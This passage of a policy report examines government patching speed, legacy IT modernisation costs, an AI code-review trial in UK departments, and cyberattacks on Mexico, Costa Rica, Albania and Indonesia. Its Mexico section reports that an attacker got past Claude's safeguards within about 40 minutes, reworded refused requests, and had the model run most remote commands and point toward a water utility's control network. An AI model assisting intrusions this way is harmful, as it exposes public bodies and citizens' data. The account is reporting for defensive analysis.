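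A median of 32 days is still slow. By the race formula given earlier, with attackers taking 190 days on average and 23% zero-days, cutting the median from 53 days to 32 would reduce the share of races an organisation loses from about 45% to 38%. The Record, which reported the same British figures, noted that the threats had grown much faster than the government's defences.

CISA called the effect of its scanning moderate. Enrolment grew over the two years, so some of the improvement could come from new members that already patched quickly. CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals* partly deals with this by following nearly 3,500 organisations that had enrolled before April 2022, which also improved on two of CISA's security goals. But Qualys's customers improved over much of the same period, and nobody has published a comparison with similar organisations that did not enrol. A government could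 make one cheaply by enrolling councils in random order and comparing the early ones with those still waiting.

### Britain's trial of AI on its own code

In June 2026 the UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre, run jointly by the NCSC and the technology department, tested whether leading AI models could find flaws in departments' code. Staff from nine government organisations met in person every week for a month. The organisers gave them access to the models and let each team build its own tools, then shared whatever worked best.

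The trial used only code that departments had already published. This code had gone through checks before publication, so teams could share it with AI companies without much further review. UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes three of the teams' methods:

- One team used a chain of six AI agents, each of which checked and challenged the previous one's conclusions. In one case an agent downgraded a finding after it discovered a backup protection. A member of the team then checked everything by hand.
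- Another team ran ordinary scanning programs first and had a model follow up their results, looking for ways to combine small weaknesses into one attack.
- A third turned an earlier audit of hundreds of services into five sets of instructions that a model could reuse on any project.

Together the teams made 407 findings, about 45 per organisation. Fees to AI companies came to £13,000, or roughly £32 per finding. Departments fixed all the critical findings and found no evidence that attackers had used any of the 407.

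The government's most detailed example is a flaw in scripts that ran automatically on GitHub when people worked on a department's code. An outsider could post a specially written comment on a proposed change, and the scripts would run part of the comment as a program. GitHub's usual protection covers changes proposed by strangers, but it did not apply here because a comment triggered the scripts. An attacker could have used the flaw to steal access keys and alter the code behind a major public service. No software maker would have released a patch because the flaw was in the department's own set-up.

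The £32 leaves out the staff time spent on checking, which Pesoli and colleagues identify as the bottleneck. The government found that the models flagged possible flaws much faster than people could check them. Departments already knew about some of the 407 findings and had contained them. Fixes for real flaws still had to go through each department's normal process for approving and installing changes.

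The trial did not measure how long repairs took, so it can't show that AI makes governments patch faster. It also covered the easier part of government software. In old tax and benefits programs, a model may not be able to distinguish a flaw from a deliberate rule. A second phase will include unpublished code, which should better show how well the method works on legacy systems.

Still, departments fixed all the critical flaws, while open-source maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws that Anthropic reported in the spring. The maintainers had much less time per flaw, so the comparison is loose. The government teams also searched code their own organisations controlled and had specialists on hand. A volunteer maintainer who gets dozens of reports from a stranger has neither advantage.

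### Orders, money, services and publicity

Binding orders have the best evidence behind them, since agencies with a binding deadline improved much more than those that only had scanning. But an agency that has to meet a three-day deadline may postpone other work or skip a test, and then suffer an outage like the NSA's. It may also report a flaw as fixed when staff have patched only the machines they know about, so the requirement in directive 26-04 to list every exposed machine may prove as useful as the deadlines.

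There is less evidence on how funding affects patching. If officials were right that the 2018–19 shutdown slowed repairs, deadlines do little when the people who have to meet them are not at work. Britain has put £210 million into a cyber action plan and is setting up a government cyber profession with better pay and training to fill specialist vacancies, but it is too early to see results. Funding the replacement of old systems can also remove the need for some patches, though much more slowly.

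Publicity alone seems to do less. The KEV catalogue is public, and in Edwards's data organisations closed half of their KEV flaws within 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. But KEV flaws were twice as likely to be rated critical, and listing made almost no difference for medium-severity flaws. Organisations also fixed flaws linked to ransomware 2.5 times faster than other KEV flaws, but CISA only began to label these publicly in October 2023, so most of that speed probably came from news of the attacks rather than the label. The share of KEV flaws that organisations fully fixed fell in 2025, when the catalogue had been public for more than three years.

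Publishing how well each agency performs might put more pressure on its managers, but it can also lead officials to lower the target, as the Department of Homeland Security did for 2019.

Shared services suit small bodies best because each one has little to fix. The British service deals with about 400 confirmed weaknesses a month across 6,000 organisations, or roughly one for every 15 organisations. A parish council or small clinic can handle that with a clear email and someone to call. Federal agencies closed more than 12 million KEV findings in under two years, counting each affected machine separately. They already know about most of those flaws, but they need enough people and spare machines to fix them without stopping a public service.

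## What does modernisation cost, and what does it return?

Replacing a large old system rarely pays for itself through better security alone. Patching mostly takes staff time, and protecting systems that cannot be patched can cost a few million dollars, but replacing a large system can cost billions. Replacement can still be worth the money if the new system is much cheaper to run, but auditors have found that agencies often save less than they promised.

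### Three separate bills

Software makers usually include patches in the support fee, so the agency mainly pays for the people who test and install them. If staff patch 50 servers every month, and each server takes two hours at £50 an hour, the work costs £60,000 a year. That figure excludes spare machines and the cost of a bad update. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted thousands of British services and cost the economy between £1.7 billion and £2.3 billion, according to the UK's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026).

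If a system can't take patches, the agency pays to keep attackers away from it. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026), an audit of the federal fund of that name, lists two such awards. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) got $5.7 million for "zero trust", a design in which the network checks every user and device instead of trusting whatever is already inside. The Social Security Administration got $23.3 million to protect personal data. Both awards covered agency-wide work, so neither is a price for isolating one old server. Some of the cost also recurs every year until the old system is gone.

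The cost of replacement varies widely. Will (2026) reported in *New TMF investments* that the Agriculture Department is getting $52.3 million to replace a payroll system that serves hundreds of thousands of federal employees. The Department of Veterans Affairs expects to spend about a thousand times as much on its patient records.

### What the 80% pays for

The US federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, and agencies typically report that about 80% goes on operating and maintaining existing systems of any age, according to GAO. Campaigners sometimes describe all of that 80% as spending on old technology. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *Pass S.3306/H.R.2985* (2026), a statement supporting renewal of the modernisation fund, says agencies spend 80 cents of every dollar on systems older than the smartphone.

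The 80% spent on upkeep covers every system already in use, not just old ones, including last year's laptops, the help desk and a new cloud subscription. It also pays many of the people who install patches, so an agency that took money from upkeep to buy a new system could end up patching more slowly.

In 2019, British government departments spent £2.3 billion of their £4.7 billion IT budget, or 49%, on keeping legacy systems going (Trendall 2021, *Legacy tech*). Most of that is not a security cost, because departments would also have to pay to run whatever replaced those systems.

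A high upkeep share is normal. DSIT found that bodies such as the benefits department and NHS England spent 70–85% of their technology budgets on upkeep, compared with 67–70% in heavily regulated private industries and about 60% among digital leaders. US agencies spend about $80 billion of a $100 billion yearly budget on upkeep. Cutting upkeep to 60% of that budget would free about $20 billion a year. Agencies could also reach 60% by leaving upkeep at $80 billion and raising spending on new systems from $20 billion to $53 billion, which would save nothing. Moving to the cloud can raise the share, because it replaces a one-off purchase with yearly fees that count as upkeep.

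Old systems cost more to run. DSIT says that maintaining legacy systems often costs three to four times as much as maintaining modern alternatives, though its example is one set of contracts, for the tax authority's COBOL systems. The Public Accounts Committee's *Government services* also points to the cost of the extra people and processes that departments need to work around old systems' limits.

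### Four attempts to replace one system

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for more than nine million veterans. Since 2001 it has tried four times to replace its patient records system, which is more than 30 years old. It abandoned the first three attempts because of poor planning, high costs and missing features, according to GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (Harris, 2026). The fourth began in 2017 and uses a commercial product that Oracle now owns.

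By March 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had committed $13.84 billion to replacing its health records system, and the new system was running at six of about 170 planned sites. Staff at the early sites had reported problems with patient safety and reliability, and in April 2023 VA halted nearly all further installations. This is a poor result for a programme meant to reduce risk. VA also has to run and secure both systems until the last site switches over.

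| Date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Until August 2026 | Almost $10 billion | Ceiling of the Oracle contract |
| 2022 | $49.8 billion | Independent estimate: 13 years of installation and 15 years of upkeep |
| August 2026 | Nearly $27 billion | New ceiling of the Oracle contract |
| September 2026 | About $48 billion | VA's estimate: installation to 2031, plus upkeep |

The contract ceiling rose about 2.7-fold. The last figure is nearly five times the first, but that is not a fivefold overrun, because the first covers one contract and the last covers the whole programme. VA's total is slightly below the independent estimate of 2022, but MOAA's *VA Said Electronic Health Record Modernization Would Cost $10 Billion* reports that the department's deputy secretary conceded his own figure was not independent.

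VA blames the higher ceiling partly on new requirements for Oracle to fix the system's problems, and says the two-year freeze added at least $1 billion. Members of Congress have asked why taxpayers are paying, since an Oracle executive told the Senate in 2022 that the company would absorb the cost of "performance or workflow" issues (Will (2026), in *Dems demand answers on EHRM contract rise as VA says lawmakers knew*).

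The same product can work elsewhere. The Defense Department finished installing it across the military health system in March 2024, seven years after starting.

Other large projects have also been delayed or gone over budget. GAO looked at 24 of the Defense Department's business IT programmes, on which the department planned to spend $10.9 billion over three years, and found several with large cost increases and delays of a year or more. Government Transformation's *Tackling the costs of legacy technology* reports that Britain's National Audit Office put the cost of delays and restarts across five digital programmes at about £3 billion. DSIT found that major digital programmes were 60% more likely than other major government projects to be rated red, and only 9% were rated green. Smaller replacements may well go better.

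### The Technology Modernization Fund

Congress set up the Technology Modernization Fund in 2017 to pay for upgrades that agencies' yearly budgets don't cover. A board chaired by the federal chief information officer picks the projects, and agencies repay some or all of the money, normally within five years. By June 2025 the fund had put $1.03 billion into 68 projects. That is about $150 million a year over seven years, or 0.15% of federal IT spending, which is too little to replace many of the government's old systems.

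GAO found that 24 projects expected to save about $1.06 billion and that the fund's projects had saved $13.5 million so far. Running the fund's office had cost $21.2 million by the end of 2024. GAO did not find the small savings surprising, because nearly all the expected savings come from projects that will not finish saving until fiscal year 2027 or later. However, VA cut its savings forecast for one login project from $210 million to $35 million, which alone lowers the expected total to about $885 million.

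Six finished projects had promised savings and had run long enough for GAO to judge.

| Project | Award | Savings promised | Savings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor: labour certificates | $3.5m | $6.5m | $1.6m, on track |
| General Services Administration: applications | $7.3m | $1.3m | $0.6m |
| Housing: move off a mainframe | $13.9m | $48.2m | None |
| USAID: zero trust | $5.7m | $0.14m | $0.14m |
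| Agriculture: speciality crops systems | $8.0m | $5.2m | $3.6m |
| Agriculture: move to the cloud | $0.22m | $0.94m | $0.57m |

Four of the six projects missed their targets. USAID's project met its target but recovered about 2% of its award, while Agriculture's cloud project missed its target by 39% and still saved 2.6 times what it cost. The six awards totalled $38.5 million, and the projects had saved $6.4 million. The housing department lowered its yearly costs by leaving the mainframe, but migration costs fully offset the savings.

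The General Services Administration, which runs the fund, objected that these figures leave out avoided costs and security improvements. GAO agreed that savings would be higher if it counted avoided costs, but the law requires it to report only on savings. Another 37 projects were never expected to save money and were meant to bring other benefits, such as lower security risk. The audit therefore can't show whether the fund improved security enough to justify its cost.

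The repayment rules may also discourage security projects. Since May 2025 the fund has prioritised projects that will repay in full, with possible exceptions for urgent cybersecurity problems. A project that only makes a break-in less likely produces no cash, so the agency has to repay from another budget. On 30 September 2026 the fund announced four new projects worth $83.4 million. Most of the money went to the payroll replacement, and the other $31.1 million went to AI tools and related systems for help desks, environmental permits and airline complaints.

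The fund's legal authority is also precarious. It lapsed in December 2025, freezing nearly $200 million, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Congressional Spending Deal Could Revive Technology Modernization Fund*. Congress then renewed it to 30 September 2026. MeriTalk reported that a stopgap spending bill moved the expiry to 11 December, and the president signed that bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Unless Congress acts again, the board can't make new investments after 11 December, though work on existing projects can continue. Such short renewals make the fund hard to rely on for an agency planning a five-year replacement.

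### Britain's £210 million

The £210 million in Britain's cyber action plan backs a central Government Cyber Unit. Ministers told departments to invest urgently in replacing legacy systems, but the central money is small for that purpose, equal to 0.8% of the £26 billion the public sector spends on digital technology each year. The environment department, Defra, alone put £312 million into work on ageing technology between 2022 and 2025 (Trendall, 2025, *Defra strategy DG sets out priorities on tackling ageing IT*). In the cyber action plan, the government also gave up its target of making every government organisation resilient to known vulnerabilities by 2030.

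Half of the respondents to DSIT's survey said that budgets for repairing legacy systems frequently went to other work. The driver licensing agency, for example, moved such money to meet a change in electric vehicle policy. The *Performance Review of Digital Spend* found that financial pressure often led departments to favour short-term savings over maintenance, which left them with more outdated systems. The Treasury and the Government Digital Service now watch for such diversions, according to PublicTechnology (2025). *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (Global Government Forum, 2026) reported that DSIT closed some of its own AI pilots in May 2026 to speed up the replacement of outdated systems.

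### A break-even calculation

A programme pays for itself on security grounds if

yearly cost < (yearly chance of a breach before − yearly chance after) × loss per breach

The table uses two values for the loss, both from the attack on the British Library: the £600,000 in direct extra costs that the Library first counted, and the later estimate of £7 million. It shows the most an organisation could spend each year and still break even. The last column is for a hypothetical breach ten times as expensive.

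| Fall in yearly chance of a breach | £0.6m loss | £7m loss | £70m loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | £6,000 | £70,000 | £700,000 |
| 3 percentage points | £18,000 | £210,000 | £2.1m |
| 10 percentage points | £60,000 | £700,000 | £7m |

If a breach costs £7 million, the £60,000 patching programme breaks even by lowering the yearly chance of one by a little under one percentage point, which seems achievable. A replacement that costs £30 million and lasts 15 years works out at £2 million a year before interest. To break even, it would have to lower the yearly chance by 29 percentage points, and few organisations face a risk that high to begin with. By the same arithmetic, Britain's £210 million plan would have to prevent 30 breaches the size of the Library's, or one for every 200 of the 6,000 public bodies that the government scans.

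The chance of a breach is the least reliable input. DSIT cites a survey in which 50% of British businesses reported a breach in the past year, but such surveys count minor incidents along with serious ones. Multiplying 50% by £7 million would give every business an expected loss of £3.5 million a year, which is far too high.

The £7 million may be too high or too low. Some of it may have bought new systems that the Library would have needed anyway, but it leaves out much of the harm to other people, such as readers whose data the attackers stole. This omission matters more in health care. An attack on Synnovis, which tests blood for London hospitals, forced the hospitals to cancel surgery, and the company's repair bill would not include any of the patients' suffering.

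Lower running costs are the biggest benefit that the formula omits. Suppose the old system costs £4 million a year to maintain and its successor £1 million, the most favourable ratio in DSIT's range. The £30 million replacement would then save £3 million a year and cost £2 million a year, so it would pay off even with no security benefit. With another £210,000 a year from a three-percentage-point fall in breach risk, the project could absorb a cost overrun of about 60%, but VA's contract ceiling rose by about 170%. If the savings never come, as happened at the housing department, the project loses about £1.8 million a year even with the security benefit.

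The cheaper measures also take effect sooner. Suppose isolating the system lowers the yearly chance of a breach by two percentage points from the first year, while replacing it takes five years and then lowers the chance by three points. Over ten years, isolation prevents average losses of £1.4 million and replacement prevents £1.05 million. Isolating the system first and then replacing it prevents £1.75 million.

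DSIT's permanent secretary, Emran Mian, told MPs in May 2026 that departments can't safely assume their most dangerous systems are also the most wasteful, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). The government's severity ratings for legacy systems don't reliably show where manual workarounds and duplicated effort are greatest, so replacing the most dangerous systems won't necessarily remove the most waste.

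### How much security is worth buying?

The best-known theoretical answer is Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's 2002 model of security investment. They found that, for two broad families of security measures, an organisation should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss.

One of the two families is easy to work through. Let *p* be the chance of a breach with no extra spending, *L* the loss, and *z* the amount spent. Suppose spending cuts the chance to *p*e^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how well the money works. The organisation wants the smallest total of spending and expected loss:

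*z* + *pL*e^(−*kz*)

The total of yearly security spending *z* and the remaining expected loss is smallest when *z* = ln(*kpL*) ÷ *k*, where *pL* is the expected yearly loss without that spending and *k* is the rate at which spending reduces it. This amount is ln(*x*) ÷ *x* of the expected loss, where *x* = *kpL*, and that share is never more than 1/e, or about 37%. With a 5% yearly chance of a £7 million breach, the expected loss is £350,000 and the most worth spending is about £129,000 a year.

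The model assumes that risk falls smoothly as spending rises, but old systems may not behave that way. If an agency gets almost no protection until it replaces an unsupported product, it could make sense to spend well past the 37% limit, up to the full reduction in expected loss. The limit also covers only losses the organisation itself bears, so a ministry that counts harm to citizens should use a larger *L*.

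Testing such models on real organisations is difficult because serious breaches are rare. If a programme cut the yearly chance of a serious breach from 5% to 2%, researchers would need about 590 organisations in the programme and another 590 outside it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year, by the usual statistical standard. Most evaluations have far fewer, so they measure patching speed or open flaws instead. CISA's 72% fall in long-open KEV flaws is one such measure, and converting it into money saved requires guessing how many of those flaws would have led to a break-in.

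Simple comparisons of spending and breaches can make security spending look less useful than it is, because organisations often spend more after an attack and those with better monitoring notice more intrusions. Companies that sell security products are biased towards overstating its usefulness.

### Why a short list of flaws saves most of the cost

Agencies can greatly reduce the cost of patching because attackers ignore most flaws. CISA estimated in 2021 that attackers had exploited about 4% of them. Suppose an agency has 100,000 open flaws, each costs £100 to fix, and attackers would use 4% of them. Fixing them all would cost £10 million. If staff knew exactly which 4,000 attackers would use, fixing only those would cost £400,000.

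Staff don't know exactly which flaws attackers would use, so suppose they fix the 10,000 that look most dangerous, and that these include 90% of those attackers would use. That costs £1 million, or about £280 for each flaw that attackers would have used. Fixing the other 90,000 would cost £9 million and cover only 400 more, at £22,500 each. Even if the staff's list included only half of the dangerous flaws, fixing the listed ones would still be nine times better value than fixing the rest.

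The real saving is smaller, because one update often fixes dozens of flaws and an agency's costs depend on how many updates it installs. Skipping the unlisted flaws would become riskier if AI made many more of them worth attacking. A short list also doesn't help with unsupported products.

### Does AI make old code cheaper to fix?

The most striking measured result comes from Defra, where the government gave teams AI tools for repairing old code. Mian told MPs that the teams did nine months of work in four weeks. Defra's staff then carried on without DSIT's help, and the government extended the pilot to four more public bodies. This is better evidence than a vendor's promise because staff used the tools on real systems. But the government was reporting on its own pilot, and the nine months is presumably an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. Other departments may not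 match Defra's nearly tenfold gain.

The modernisation fund's website says the Agriculture Department's new payroll platform, built around AI and automation, will save taxpayers millions. The project is unfinished, so this forecast deserves less weight than the results of the fund's finished projects, which show how such forecasts can turn out.

Making coding ten times cheaper would not make a whole replacement ten times cheaper. If rewriting code makes up 30% of the cost, the saving is 27%. The £30 million system from the earlier example would then cost about £22 million, and breach risk would still have to fall by 21 percentage points for it to pay for itself on security alone. VA bought a commercial product, so it did not need to translate its old program. Only 42% of its $13.84 billion went on the records contract, and the rest paid for things like infrastructure, programme management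 and work by its own health service.

Translation also has to preserve what the old program does. In a benefits system, a strange line of code may be a mistake or a rule that Parliament passed in 1987, and a model can copy it without anyone finding out which. Somebody who knows the rules has to check the result, and few such people are left. A bad translation could cause wrong payments to thousands of people or add new flaws to a program that had been stable for decades.

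AI may therefore reduce the cost of repairing old systems more than the cost of replacing them. A ministry that can fix flaws in its own forty-year-old program in weeks has less reason to spend £30 million on a new one to improve security. This works only while the program's language, operating system and hardware are still supported, because the ministry cannot fix flaws in those products itself.

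## What is different in middle-income countries?

Between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody used commercial AI models to break into about nine public bodies in Mexico and take very large numbers of records. The attacker relied on published vulnerabilities and passwords that nobody had changed, as attackers do in richer countries. But Mexican agencies have less money and fewer specialists for repairs, and they publish less after an attack.

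Mexico, Indonesia, Albania and Kenya are middle-income countries, which the World Bank defines as those with a yearly income per person of very roughly $1,100 to $14,000.

### The attack on Mexican public bodies

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the attack while searching online for traces of hackers at work. The attacker had left long conversations with Anthropic's model Claude where outsiders could read them. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit listed these victims:

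- the federal tax authority, SAT
- the national electoral institute
- the state governments of Mexico State, Jalisco, Michoacán and Tamaulipas
- Mexico City's civil registry
- the water utility in Monterrey

Later accounts give the total as nine.

Gambit's technical report measured how much of the work the models did. According to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*, the attacker gave 1,088 instructions, which led to 5,317 commands on the victims' computers, about five per instruction. Claude ran about 75% of the remote commands. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released eight months before the attack began, turned data from 305 internal servers into 2,597 reports on how the agencies' systems fitted together. Hackread says this let one person do the work of a team.

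The attacker may not have been very skilled. Thomson Reuters cites their request for a program in "Python or something like that" as a sign that they knew little about programming.

The files Gambit recovered included 20 scripts for exploiting 20 vulnerabilities with CVE numbers. All 20 flaws were therefore public, and patches probably existed for most of them. The news accounts don't give the flaws' ages or identify which ones let the attacker in. Gambit's researchers concluded that the agencies had not updated their software or changed their passwords often enough, and that updating the software and dividing up their networks could have stopped the attack. This matches what Britain's NCSC said in November about AI-assisted attacks in general.

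### What the attacker failed to do

In January 2026, the attacker got into the office network of Monterrey's water utility. Claude then identified a server that connected this network to the equipment that runs the water system, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in such equipment. The attacker tried to log in to the server and failed. The industrial security firm Dragos analysed more than 350 files from the intrusion and found no sign that anyone had reached the control systems (*AI in the Breach*).

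Dragos concluded that the AI used only known techniques. The AI turned them into working tools within hours, where a person would have needed days or weeks, and supplied knowledge of industrial systems that the attacker lacked. Dragos, which sells monitoring for control networks, recommends that utilities monitor theirs as well as patch. The recommendation still seems sensible, since the attacker's only obstacle was one login page.

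The attacker also built a service that produced fake tax certificates from real taxpayers' data. Thomson Reuters reports that the attacker could not forge the certificates' digital seal. Anyone who checked the seal would have spotted the fake, but a landlord or bank clerk who only looked at the page might have accepted it.

### Where the accounts differ

Gambit published its first findings on 24 February and a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions*. Gambit announced $61 million in funding along with the first findings, so it had a commercial reason to make the attack sound dramatic. Several of the organisations involved dispute parts of its account.

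| Question | Gambit's findings | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| How many attackers? | One person (Hackread) | A small group (Live Science) |
| How long did it last? | About a month (February account) | Two and a half months (April account) |
| Was the electoral institute breached? | Yes | The institute found no unauthorised access |
| Was Jalisco breached? | Yes, including 37 database servers | The state says only federal networks were affected |
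| Did OpenAI's models help? | Yes, with 2,597 reports | OpenAI says its tools refused |

The tax authority did not comment at first, but SC Media later reported that the authority had dismissed the breach too. In December, the authority had denied a separate claim about its invoicing app (Mexico Business News, *SAT Denies Claims of Data Breach*, 2025).

Anthropic's response is the best support for Gambit's account. The company investigated, banned the accounts and confirmed that the attacker had got past Claude's safeguards. Getting past them took about 40 minutes, according to Live Science. Claude still refused some requests afterwards, but the attacker usually found another way to ask. OpenAI's statement is harder to reconcile with the files, though its models may have refused to help with break-ins while still summarising data that the attacker had already stolen.

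The record counts are also unreliable. Gambit reported 195 million taxpayer records, but Mexico has only about 130 million people. *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (Valverde, 2026) says the records cover both individuals and entities, which explains part of the gap. Hackread gives 220 million civil records from Mexico City, while Live Science quotes a figure of 295, probably missing the word "million". If the attacker copied all the tax and civil records and they fit in the 150 gigabytes that Gambit reported in February, each would average about 360 characters, enough for a name, an address and a few numbers. The attacker may also have had access to many more records than they copied.

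In June 2026, e-consulta's *Hackean 9 dependencias mexicanas y roban 405 millones de registros, reportan* (2026) also described a theft from nine Mexican bodies. The victims included a public health service, a lender to workers, the national login system and the country's largest university. Only the tax authority is on both lists of victims, so this was probably a different incident.

Mexico may not be the only target in the region. Trend Micro identified two campaigns in which AI agents helped attack governments and financial organisations in Latin America. The groups behind the campaigns worked independently but used very similar tactics.

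### A leak that needed only passwords

In late January 2026, during the same weeks as the AI-assisted attack, a group called Chronus published 2.3 terabytes of data from Mexican federal and state bodies and political parties. Salles Sainz Grant Thornton's *Ciberataque filtró datos de instituciones federales, estatales y partidistas en México* (2026) puts the number of people affected at more than 36 million. One register of health insurance members made up 1.8 terabytes (78%) of the data. Chronus published about 15 times as much data as Gambit says the AI-assisted attacker took, and none of the accounts of the Chronus leak mentions AI.

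Mexico's digital agency, ATDT, acknowledged that some of the access came through valid usernames and passwords, which it then had to disable. Salles Sainz Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, also blames obsolete systems, some more than 20 years old, and platforms that private contractors ran without proper maintenance, patching or supervision. The firm says no official technical report exists.

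Particle.news' *Mexico's Digital Agency Says No New Federal Data Leak After 'Chronus' Claims* reports the agency's defence that core federal systems were intact, the files came from earlier leaks, and the entry points were old platforms that outside vendors ran for state or decentralised bodies. This may all be true, but it doesn't help patients whose medical details are online. It also means that hardening the central ministries would not have protected the systems that leaked.

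Some leaks come from people who already have access. In September 2025, data on nearly 20 million pensioners of the Mexican Social Security Institute leaked, and the institute blamed an insider. Silikn, a Mexican security company, estimates that insiders cause about 70% of breaches in government institutions, counting careless staff and former employees whose passwords still work. The estimate is hard to check, but if it is roughly right, patching can prevent only a minority of Mexico's leaks.

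According to Valverde, the anticorruption ministry was investigating in March whether outsiders or insiders had caused the breaches that Gambit reported. In October El Imparcial's *IMSS, SAT y SHF* (2026) reported that the ministry had found failures to protect personal data at the Social Security Institute, the tax authority and the federal mortgage bank. El Imparcial does not link these failures to the AI-assisted attack.

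An agency learns less from another agency's breach when nobody explains how it happened. After it was attacked, the British Library published a review that other institutions could use. Mexican agencies mostly issued denials, so a town council that runs the same outdated software still doesn't know which flaw to fix first.

### Who patches, and how quickly?

Verizon, Qualys and Tenable do not break down their patching figures by national income, so the figures cannot show whether a Mexican, Kenyan or Indonesian ministry patches faster or slower than the median of 43 days for organisations in general.

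Mexico publishes counts of attacks, but they are incomplete and hard to compare. Quadratín's *México enfrenta escalada de ciberataques; advierten riesgos para la seguridad nacional* (2026) reports that the defence ministry detected and blocked 24,161 events between January and September 2026, 30.7% more than in all of 2025. That implies about 18,500 events in 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about 74%. The security ministry counted 31 million blocked intrusion attempts in 2025, more than 1,600 times the defence ministry's implied total for that year. The two ministries evidently count different things, and neither figure includes attacks that got through.

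During the PHP emergency of October 2026, Mexican public bodies and companies took websites offline as a precaution because their servers ran outdated versions of PHP, according to Almomento's *Ciberamenazas aceleradas por IA* (2026), published eight days after the patch came out. Zócalo's *México enfrenta récord de ciberataques y brecha tecnológica* (2026) also describes temporary closures of government websites. The Dutch government closed sites too, so a closure alone is not a sign of poor security, but an agency running a version of PHP that is no longer supported has to upgrade before it can reopen.

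The best international comparison is of infections by Conficker, a worm that spread through a Windows flaw Microsoft had patched in 2008. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked infected machines by country for six years. Much of the difference between countries was associated with how developed their communications technology was and how much unlicensed software people used. Most of the machines did not belong to governments, so the study shows where old flaws last longest but not how ministries compare.

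Unlicensed software is common in many middle-income countries. BSA, a trade group for software makers, estimated that in 2017 it made up 83% of the software installed on personal computers in Indonesia, 74% in Kenya and 49% in Mexico, compared with 15% in the United States. BSA's members benefit from high estimates, and ministries may use less unlicensed software than households do. Still, people who use unlicensed copies often turn off updates because they fear an update will disable the program. An agency that uses unlicensed software could reduce its risk by buying licences or switching to free software that gets regular patches.

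### Why a good score can be misleading

The best-known international ranking is the Global Cybersecurity Index of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. It awards points for a country's laws, technical bodies, organisation, training and international cooperation. The index put Indonesia in its highest tier in September 2024, three months after ransomware shut down an Indonesian national data centre that had almost no backups.

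Both facts can be true because a country gets credit on the index for setting up things like a strategy and a national response team, whether or not anybody has patched the land registry. The index is useful for finding countries that lack even these basics, but a high score isn't a good reason for a treasury to cut the security budget.

The Organization of American States and the Inter-American Development Bank publish reports on cybersecurity in Latin America and the Caribbean. They use an Oxford University model to rate countries on five levels, from "start-up" to "dynamic", in areas such as policy, skills and technical standards. In the 2020 report, only 7 of 32 countries had a plan to protect critical infrastructure, while 20 had some kind of response team. A response team can warn an agency about a flaw, but someone at the agency still has to install the patch.

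### Costa Rica, Albania and Indonesia

Three earlier attacks show what such weaknesses cost. None of them is known to have depended on AI.

Costa Rica was an upper-middle-income country in April 2022, when the Conti ransomware gang attacked its finance ministry. The World Bank moved it into the high-income group in 2025. The ministry shut down its tax and customs systems, and importers went back to paper forms. The customs system stayed offline for about two months. Business groups put the losses at about $30 million a day, though some of that trade went through later. The government refused to pay a $10 million ransom, which the gang then doubled. President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency. At the end of May, a second gang attacked the public health service, which had to switch off its digital medical records.

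Security researchers traced the first attack to a stolen login for the finance ministry's remote access. If they were right, a second login factor would have helped more than any patch. Most of the cost fell outside the ministry, and importers lost far more than the ministry would have spent on new servers. If an attack cost the country $30 million a day for ten days, the loss would be $300 million, so the country would break even by spending $3 million a year to reduce the yearly chance of such an attack by one percentage point.

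Albania is the clearest example of why patching matters. In July 2022, hackers working for the Iranian state encrypted and wiped government computers and took public services offline. The FBI and CISA found that the hackers had broken in about 14 months earlier through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software. Microsoft had released a patch in early 2019, about two years before the break-in. Even a patch applied months late, rather than within three days, could have stopped this attack. Staff also had more than a year to notice the intruders.

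The disruption was worse because the Albanian government had recently moved most public services online and closed many of its in-person counters. Albania cut diplomatic ties with Iran in September. Prosecutors later asked a court to put five public IT officials under house arrest for failing to protect the systems. Punishing staff may get some servers patched, but it also gives other administrators a reason not to report problems.

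In Indonesia, the most important weakness was a lack of backups. On 20 June 2024, ransomware hit a temporary national data centre in Surabaya that served more than 200 public bodies. Immigration systems failed, and queues built up at airports. Officials later blamed how someone had used a password. The attackers demanded $8 million, which the government refused to pay. The head of the national cyber agency told parliament that 98% of the centre's data had no backup. Agencies could pay for backups but did not have to, and the communications minister said that many had gone without because of tight budgets.

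The attackers then apologised and released the decryption key for free in early July, but no government can plan on that. The government made backups compulsory after the attack, though doing so earlier would have cost much less.

### Money, staff and suppliers

Several ordinary constraints make hardening more difficult in middle-income countries. Rich countries have most of them too, in a milder form.

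A ministry usually buys software from foreign companies at prices set in dollars or euros, but the government collects taxes in its own currency. If that currency loses 20% of its value against the dollar, a budget that paid for 1,000 licences priced in dollars now pays for 800. Egypt's pound went from about 16 to the dollar in early 2022 to almost 50 in 2024, which roughly tripled the local price of any licence billed in dollars. Free software avoids the licence fee, though the ministry still needs people who can maintain it.

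Procurement can leave a system without patches even when the agency has money for support. Suppose an agency must hold a new tender for its support contract every three years, and the old contract lapses for four months while the tender runs. The system is then unsupported 11% of the time. Under Britain's definition, even the agency's newest server can become legacy during those gaps. Multi-year contracts or automatic extensions would help, but the supplier would face less competition.

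Political changes interrupt long projects. Salles Sainz Grant Thornton cites Mexico's constant changes of government and of projects, along with low investment, as problems. Mexican municipal governments generally last three years, which is less time than many system replacements take, so mayors have little reason to start projects that their successors will finish.

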